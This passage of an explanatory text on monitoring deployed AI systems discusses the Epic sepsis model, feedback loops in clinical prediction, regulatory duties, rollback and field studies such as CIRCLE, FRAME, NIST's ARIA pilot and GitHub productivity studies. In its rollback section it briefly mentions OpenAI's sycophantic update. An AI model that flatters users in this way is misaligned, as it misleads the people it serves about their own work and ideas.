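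A disagreement is better evidence if the expert decided first. In some phases of *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a study in England's health service, pathologists had to lock their own report before they could see the software's output, so the software could not have influenced those reports. This method requires the pathologist to do the full work on each case it is used on, so a hospital that wants to save time can use it only on a sample.

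Outcomes that arrive late measure the model's past performance. In breast screening, an interval cancer may appear almost two years after the model missed it, and by then the clinic may be using another version. The earliest outcomes can also be misleading, because cancers that cause symptoms within a month may differ from those that take two years.

### What a labelled sample costs

Experts can label a random sample of cases without waiting for outcomes. To estimate a recall of about 0.9 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs

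n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 140

cases. Only real cases count towards recall, so if 1 per cent of patients have the illness, experts have to label about 14,000 random records to find 140. At three minutes a record, that takes 700 hours.

Estimating precision takes much less labeling than estimating recall, because every flagged case counts toward the estimate. About 385 labels, or about 19 hours of labeling, are enough to estimate precision to within 0.05, whatever its value. But a team that monitors only precision to save time would miss a new form of the illness that the model never flags. The flagged patients would look the same as before, so precision would stay steady while recall fell.

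The team can estimate recall with fewer labels by sampling more heavily from records where it expects to find missed cases, such as those with scores just below the threshold. It then weights each label to correct for the uneven sampling, so a label from a group where experts read one record in 100 counts 100 times. How many labels this saves depends on how well the team guesses where the misses are. A model can also miss a case confidently, as the airport network did with faded signs, so some of the sample must come from the lowest scores.

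### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical centre and published the results in 2021. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

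Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, so only about 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an early warning is meant to help.

Epic's sepsis model had problems from the start. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong and colleagues list as a possible reason for its poor results elsewhere. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on the order can score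 well without telling the doctor anything new.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 hospital visits, after each of the four health systems had tuned it.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that finds 60% of cases | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
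| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But the thresholds differ so much that a hospital cannot safely copy another's. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would miss more than 40 per cent of its cases.

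Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, using its highest score, and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. There were 6 false alerts for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second. The count by stay looks better partly because it ignores early false alerts for patients who later develop sepsis. The hourly count is closer to the experience of nurses, who have to respond to each alert.

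Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because an early false alert could suppress a later correct one. A hospital that changes its silencing rule therefore has to retest the system even if the model has not changed.

Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, despite its published failures, while 95 were using the second. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model performed worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model's warnings may therefore be least reliable at the hospitals that could benefit most from them.

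### Models that change their own evidence

A useful warning can make the model look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's pressure never drops, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop low blood pressure without the warnings. The model flags 80 of them and 120 others, and doctors prevent low blood pressure in 50 of the 80.

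| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, pressure drops | 80 | 30 |
| Flagged, pressure does not drop | 120 | 170 |
| Not flagged, pressure drops | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, pressure does not drop | 780 | 780 |
| Measured recall | 80% | 60% |
| Measured precision | 40% | 15% |

If the doctors saved all 80, measured recall would be zero, and a hospital that looked only at the scores might switch off a model that had helped prevent every case it flagged.

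Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose adding the prevented cases back when calculating precision. In the example, the warnings prevented low pressure in 5 per cent of all patients and the model flagged 20 per cent, so the corrected precision is 0.15 + 0.05/0.20 = 0.40. Nobody can observe the 5 per cent directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how much treatment increased after the model's release and how well the treatment works. Their method recovered the true values in simulations, but it relies on the untestable assumption that the analysts have accounted for everything that affects both who gets treated and who gets ill.

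The hospital could also withhold the warnings from a few randomly chosen patients. This gives an unbiased estimate, but it is hard to justify once staff rely on the warnings.

Other feedback makes a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

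Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survived six months. Under the new policy, the second group goes untreated and 20 of them survive, so 30 more patients die. The model's AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because survival now differs more between the two groups it separates. A team that monitored only the AUC would record an improvement.

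A model's alerts can also lead to the labels that make them appear correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, and an alert may prompt both orders. They found no significant rise in the recorded sepsis rate after the new version's release, which is somewhat reassuring. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because their hospitals ran the model in shadow mode, so no doctor saw its scores. Once a model is live, the hospital needs to track patients' outcomes and treatments as well as the model's accuracy, and it needs separate field studies to learn how staff use the model.

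### Hazards that appear in use

A team with accurate labels may still be monitoring the wrong requirement. The prostate cancer software that Paterson and colleagues mention can leave part of a tumour off its map of a slide. A monitor that only compared the software's reports with the pathologists' diagnoses would still count that slide as a success.

The incomplete map matters because the software uses it to calculate the tumour's length and the percentage of the sample it occupies. Doctors take these figures into account when deciding whether a patient can safely go without immediate treatment. The developers had trained the detector only on whole-slide diagnoses, so the labels did not show where the cancer was.

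In the original study, *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) are more cautious than Paterson and colleagues about calling the problem new. They describe the hazard's definition as "more refined" than the one used in development and rate the risk as minor, partly because a pathologist makes the final diagnosis. Use of the software seems to have led to a more specific description of a known kind of error rather than revealed an entirely new danger.

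Jia and colleagues found such problems by mapping the hospital's workflow and asking, at each step, what would happen if information was missing, late, wrong or unwanted. One hospital did not allow the software to receive patients' identities, so its results had to be matched to patients afterwards, and a mismatch could give one patient another's result. The hospital's system therefore creates a separate link for each patient, which the pathologist uses to open the results. Jia and colleagues think the assessment for regulatory approval had probably already considered mismatches in general, but studying a particular hospital's workflow can add more specific causes, such as the step that removes patients' identities.

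Someone therefore has to review the hazards and requirements as well as the scores, especially after a change in workflow. If the team decides that the map matters, it needs a new requirement, such as a minimum share of cancerous tissue that the map must cover. Experts then have to outline the cancer on a sample of slides to check whether the map meets that requirement.

### Legal duties after release

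The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. Suppliers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them too, and must suspend use and inform the supplier if they find a serious risk. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

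The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving medical devices, usually within 30 days. But a gradual fall in accuracy may not trigger a report. Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that regular reporting doesn't cover worse performance for a particular group of patients or a poor fit with a hospital's workflow.

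The FDA can order further surveillance of particular devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it also proposed that manufacturers of AI devices describe how they will monitor performance after release, but such guidance is not binding even when final. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including the tests each change must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within it without applying again each time.

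Records that satisfy a regulator may still be poor evidence of how good a system is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about driverless cars. US companies must report certain crashes, but the reports don't include the distance driven. A company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles would therefore look safer than one with 40 crashes in 10 million miles, although it has 10 crashes per million miles and the other has 4. As in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, these rates are comparable only if both fleets drive on similar roads.

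The reporting rules can also change. California has expanded its requirements for driverless cars, so a rise in reported events may come from the new rules rather than worse driving. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state in advance what they are comparing, over how much use, under which conditions and with whose data. Their proposal is untested, but a company that does not record how much its system is used may be unable to reconstruct that figure later.

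### Retesting, rollback and withdrawal

Before a team sees its monitoring results, it should decide which ones will make it act. Otherwise, it may explain away bad ones. Suppose it labels 140 real cases each quarter and investigates whenever measured recall falls below 0.85. If the true recall stays at 0.9, this rule gives a false alarm roughly once in ten years. If recall drops to 0.8, the rule will probably catch it in the first quarter. But if recall drops to exactly 0.85, each quarter's check has only about an even chance of catching it. If patients missed before the drop is caught could die, the team needs larger or more frequent samples.

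Events such as a new model version, a new scanner or a change in who uses the output should trigger an immediate retest, even between quarterly tests. Paragon Health Institute proposes less frequent routine tests for devices whose results stay stable. This saves work, but a software update can still change a device's performance after a long stable period, so these events must still trigger a retest.

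Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, works when the new version caused the problem, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update. The team must have kept the old version, and it must still run with the current equipment. Rollback won't help if the patients or the illness have changed, because the old version learned from even older data. The team then has to restrict the system to conditions where it still works, retrain it or withdraw it. A retrained model needs fresh test data, since the cases that exposed the fault are now part of its training data.

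Withdrawing a model is safe only if people can work without it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on a model needs a fallback, such as regular checks by nurses, and has to practise it while the model is still working.

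## Studying the model's effects on work, people and institutions

The imaginary hospital's monitoring plan covers only five assumptions, all listed in advance. If junior doctors stop learning to recognise sepsis because the software does it for them, all five checks can look normal for years. A model can also create work for colleagues who never use it, serve some patients worse than others, be used in ways nobody tested, or save time without improving anyone's care. A randomised trial can miss these effects too, because it compares only the outcomes its designers chose. Finding them requires studying how people work after the model is introduced.

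### From output to outcome

It helps to start with a guess about how a model's output could affect people. Holmes and colleagues, whose context specification produced the list of concerns about the rail operator's hiring software, call such a guess a "linking mechanism". It connects what the system does to how people use it, and that use to an outcome. For example, the software's ranking might influence a hurried recruiter's choice, and therefore who gets the job.

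An evaluator can build a chain of these links by asking who receives the output, what they do differently because of it, and whom that affects next, until the chain reaches the goal. For each link, the evaluator then needs an observation that would show it failing. The table lists the links and observations for an invented school where a chatbot writes quizzes for teachers.

| Link | How it could fail | What to observe |
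|---|---|---|
| The chatbot writes a quiz | It leaves out a required topic | The quiz, compared with the syllabus |
| The teacher checks it | The teacher stops checking | Edits before the class takes the quiz |
| Students take it | Weaker readers can't follow the wording | Results by reading level |
| Students learn the subject | They learn only what the quizzes cover | An exam written without the chatbot |

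The chain should also include the model's effects on other people's work. If a chatbot saves a teacher an hour on quizzes, but a teaching assistant spends an extra hour rewording them for weaker readers, the work has only moved from one person to the other. A head teacher who asks only the teachers will hear that the chatbot saves time and won't learn about the assistant's extra work.

### Finding the missing links

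Observation is the best way to find links nobody guessed. An evaluator can sit with a teacher for a whole session of quiz preparation, then follow a quiz to the assistant and the students. Interviewers usually get more useful answers by asking people to describe the last quiz that went wrong than by asking their opinion of the chatbot.

A few days of observation can establish that an effect exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. People may also work more carefully while someone watches, and enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a workplace study in which observation contradicted the expected gain. Employees who had generative AI worked on several tasks at once and took on work outside their old jobs, so their days became more intense and fragmented.

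Diaries and logs extend the study over months. The school could ask teachers to note twice a week what they used the chatbot for, what they corrected and when they gave up, and compare the notes with the software's record of edits. The logs show when behaviour changed, and the diaries help explain the change. However, a log doesn't record a teacher rewriting a quiz on paper, and busy people abandon diaries. They also misjudge time, as METR's programmers did. To detect a loss of skill, the school also needs teachers to write a quiz unaided at the start and end of the year.

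When a model is rolled out in stages, the sites still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. Suppose ten schools get a chatbot in September, and their teachers' weekly preparation time falls from 10 hours to 8. In ten schools still waiting for it, preparation time falls from 10 hours to 9.5, perhaps because the timetable is lighter. The chatbot's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a saving of 1.5 hours a week. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the chatbot, preparation time would have changed equally in both groups, which is doubtful if the keenest schools went first. Choosing the order at random removes that bias.

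Once the waiting schools start using the chatbot too, comparing them with the first ten no longer isolates its effect. If the waiting schools save 1.5 hours in the spring while the first ten save another hour through practice, the comparison will show a saving of only half an hour. The analyst should compare new starters only with schools that have not begun.

Incident reports are the cheapest method and can reveal harms that no evaluator imagined. However, even many reports show only that a harm can happen, not how often it does. Schwartz and Waters warn that incident logs lag behind events. They also warn of survivorship bias, because people who have stopped using a tool do not report its faults.

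### CIRCLE in a classroom

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027; first released in February 2026) arranges these methods into six stages, each of which produces a document for the next. Its example is a classroom chatbot that teachers and students may come to rely on too much.

1. **Contextualize.** This stage is context specification. After consulting school leaders, teachers and the community, evaluators define over-reliance as teachers and students deferring their own decisions and judgements to the chatbot.
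2. **Identify.** They make the property observable, for example as a change in how teachers review content, and choose methods that could detect it. A benchmark can't, because it involves no teachers.
3. **Represent.** They run trials with teachers from different schools, with different seniority and experience of AI. Participants first learn how the system works and how it is known to fail. Automated tests can run on the same scenarios.
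4. **Compare.** They score what happened against written rubrics. One measure is how often a teacher checks a generated quiz for the required learning outcomes, and they study it alongside students' results and chat transcripts.
5. **Learn.** They discuss the findings with the participants and rewrite them in plain language for those who have to decide.
6. **Extend.** They keep watching after the decision, at the level of the district, school, classroom and individual, without turning this into surveillance. What they find leads to a new context brief.

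The plan needs correcting before anyone follows it, because a teacher who checks fewer quizzes may have learned, correctly, that the chatbot rarely leaves anything out. Giving teachers some quizzes with a topic deliberately left out would help evaluators tell justified trust from over-reliance.

If a study recruits extra people who don't use AI, it should give each of their answers less weight. Schwartz and colleagues suggest giving them more. If non-users are 20 per cent of teachers and 40 per cent of the sample, each of their answers should get a weight of one half. Otherwise the study overstates their views when it describes teachers in general.

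CIRCLE is a proposal illustrated with a classroom example. No trial has shown that a school would make better decisions by following its six stages.

### A shared laboratory and a government pilot

Few schools could run such a study alone. In March 2026, Schwartz and Waters described FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that would run the trials centrally. In its "testing sandbox", large panels of remote participants would use commercial systems for realistic tasks and report how they adapted, worked around or abandoned them. The software would also log whether participants overrode the AI or went back to their old way of working.

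FRAME's main additions to CIRCLE are this shared equipment and the standing panels. As in CIRCLE, automated tests accompany the human trials. In FRAME, these are scripted chatbot sessions that go through the same scenarios as the panels. Suppose the scripts complete 90 per cent of requests to rebook a train, but panel members complete 60 per cent. The 30-point gap comes from how real people phrase requests, misread answers and give up, which FRAME's founders call "user entropy". A "metrics hub" would publish the results as indicators, including rework, over-reliance, success across dialects and the extra effort some groups need to get the same result.

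FRAME is still building this and has published no results. Its panels would also work in recreated settings, which leave out the colleagues who end up with the extra work. Organisations can pay to have their own uses tested, although FRAME says sponsors have no say over methods or publication.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried something similar on a small scale. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming has people try to make it break its rules, and field testing has people use it normally. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel.

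The tasks are harmless stand-ins. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information that an application should withhold. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the public red-teaming exercise, whose qualifying round was open to any adult living in the United States.

Annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. In the full report, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable for its task.

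| Level of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each column is the worst of the three levels' scores. The TV guide scored worst in field testing, so testing it with fixed prompts alone would have made it look safer. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts. The questions were not identical across levels, which may explain part of each difference.

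Ordinary users and annotators also disagreed about the same field tests. Users gave the TV guide a worse score than the annotators did (5.00 against 3.58) but gave the meal planner a better one (2.03 against 3.56). One possible reason is that a user can enjoy a recipe without noticing an ingredient they should avoid. In 111 of their 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators could not tell.

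The pilot shows that the three levels can be combined and can produce different results, but it covers only the early part of the outcome chain. Testers report on a questionnaire how likely they are to cook the meal, which measures intention, and a single session can't reveal a dependence that grows over a school year. NIST's design document leaves workforce effects to a possible later expansion. NIST has continued the work and lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations dated September 2026. UMBC (2026) reports that NIST is also seeking comments on a separate four-stage framework for designing evaluations.

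### Twice the code, the same number of downloads

Programming offers the best data on a whole chain because software records most of the steps. Programmers save related edits as a "commit", submit a group of commits for review as a "pull request", and eventually package the product as a "release".

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

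| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The study's headline figures are about 180 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases. Both come from adding the two columns, and the commit figure also includes another 34 per cent from agents that work on their own. The release figure leaves out these agents because Demirer and colleagues could not isolate their contribution.

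People tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which could inflate all these numbers. The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI. Commits settled about 23 per cent higher after people adopted Docker, far below the 109 per cent for agents.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort that AI has not changed. If the arriving work grows A-fold, the stage's output grows by a factor of

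G = (0.75 A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the constants to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Applied again at each later stage, the formula predicts 9 per cent more releases, and the measured increase was 10 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 per cent, because people still have to do part of the work.

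Agents exceeded that ceiling, which suggests that they also help with the later stages. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it fits two constants to only five data points, so it is more useful for explaining bottlenecks than for forecasting.

The last question is whether anyone uses the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together collected roughly as many ratings in their first three months as before, and downloads of new Android apps also stayed roughly flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

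Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the extra apps did not give users better matches for their needs. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would still have grown from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may well have found an app that suits them better, even though total use did not rise. The study also can't show whether the new apps are poor or just hard to find among so many others.

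A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), seems more encouraging. It covered 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that programmers later undid ("reverted") did not rise.

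The share of the increase that AI caused is less certain. Developers at this company chose when to start, so the study resembles a staged roll-out in which start dates were not assigned at random. A simple before-and-after model estimates the average effect of adoption at 42 per cent. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started estimate it at 14 and 18 per cent, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

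The two studies found similar increases in pull requests. Demirer and colleagues' estimates add up to about 2.5 times as many, and developers at the company studied by He and colleagues produced about 2.1 times as many. The second study stopped at that stage, but Demirer and colleagues also measured releases and use, where most of the gain disappeared. A low revert rate doesn't contradict this, because developers don't need to revert a working feature just because customers don't use it.

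The number of faults can also rise while the share of changes reverted stays the same. If programmers revert 2 per cent of 1,000 changes and later 2 per cent of 2,000, customers have met twice as many bad changes. Reverts per developer rose at the company, though more slowly than pull requests. Bug fixes rose faster than new features, but the data can't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

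Meanwhile, more of the work shifted to reviewers, who each handled twice as many pull requests as before. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review grew to cover 84 per cent. Because the company's target counted merged changes, it reflected the extra speed but not the heavier review load or the decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap across 224 organisations, where people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

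A company in this position would do better to measure the bottleneck and the goal. It could record how long reviewers spend on each change, test whether they catch planted faults, and count how many new features customers still use three months after release. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, a need that a company would not discover by counting commits.

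### Whether such studies are worth the trouble

Schwartz and colleagues concede that studies like these are slower and more expensive than automated tests. Some of the slowness is unavoidable because the effects take time to appear. At He's company, the estimated effect of adoption was a factor of 1.51 after three months and 1.99 after nine, so a quick study would have missed much of the increase. But a school that waits nine months for an answer will already have exposed a year group to the chatbot. It could instead start with a few classes and set a date for deciding whether to continue.

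FRAME makes large studies affordable by sharing panels and equipment among many organisations, but a recreated classroom loses some of the local detail the studies are meant to capture. A small organisation can still draw a chain in an afternoon and interview five people along it, including at least one who never uses the model. Even that may be more than the risk justifies for a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes.

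Comparing sites is harder. CIRCLE and FRAME rely on common definitions and scoring rules, which are still unproven. NIST warns that comparisons between the applications in its pilot table are not meaningful, because each did a different task. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Branching Out* how the scores are built, and add that without better ways to measure uncertainty, the scores are more suitable for describing systems than for comparing them. The two programming studies could be compared only on pull requests, which both counted. Sites that want to learn from each other should therefore agree on a few counts at named links and let each site decide the rest of its study.

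The most serious objection is that new model versions make measurements out of date. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of the coding agent Claude Code on early adopters' commits rose sharply once a new model, Opus 4.5, came out, so a figure from a few months earlier was already too low. The links in a chain usually hold for longer than the numbers attached to them, since a faster model sends even more work to the same reviewers. But a better model can also remove a bottleneck, for instance if automated review becomes good enough to replace human review, so each new version is a reason to recheck the links it is most likely to change.

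FRAME proposes speeding this up with simulated users based on its earlier panels. Like the simulated readers in the headline tests, these users could reproduce only the kinds of behaviour that earlier participants showed. If students find a new use for next year's chatbot, researchers will have to observe real students to discover it.
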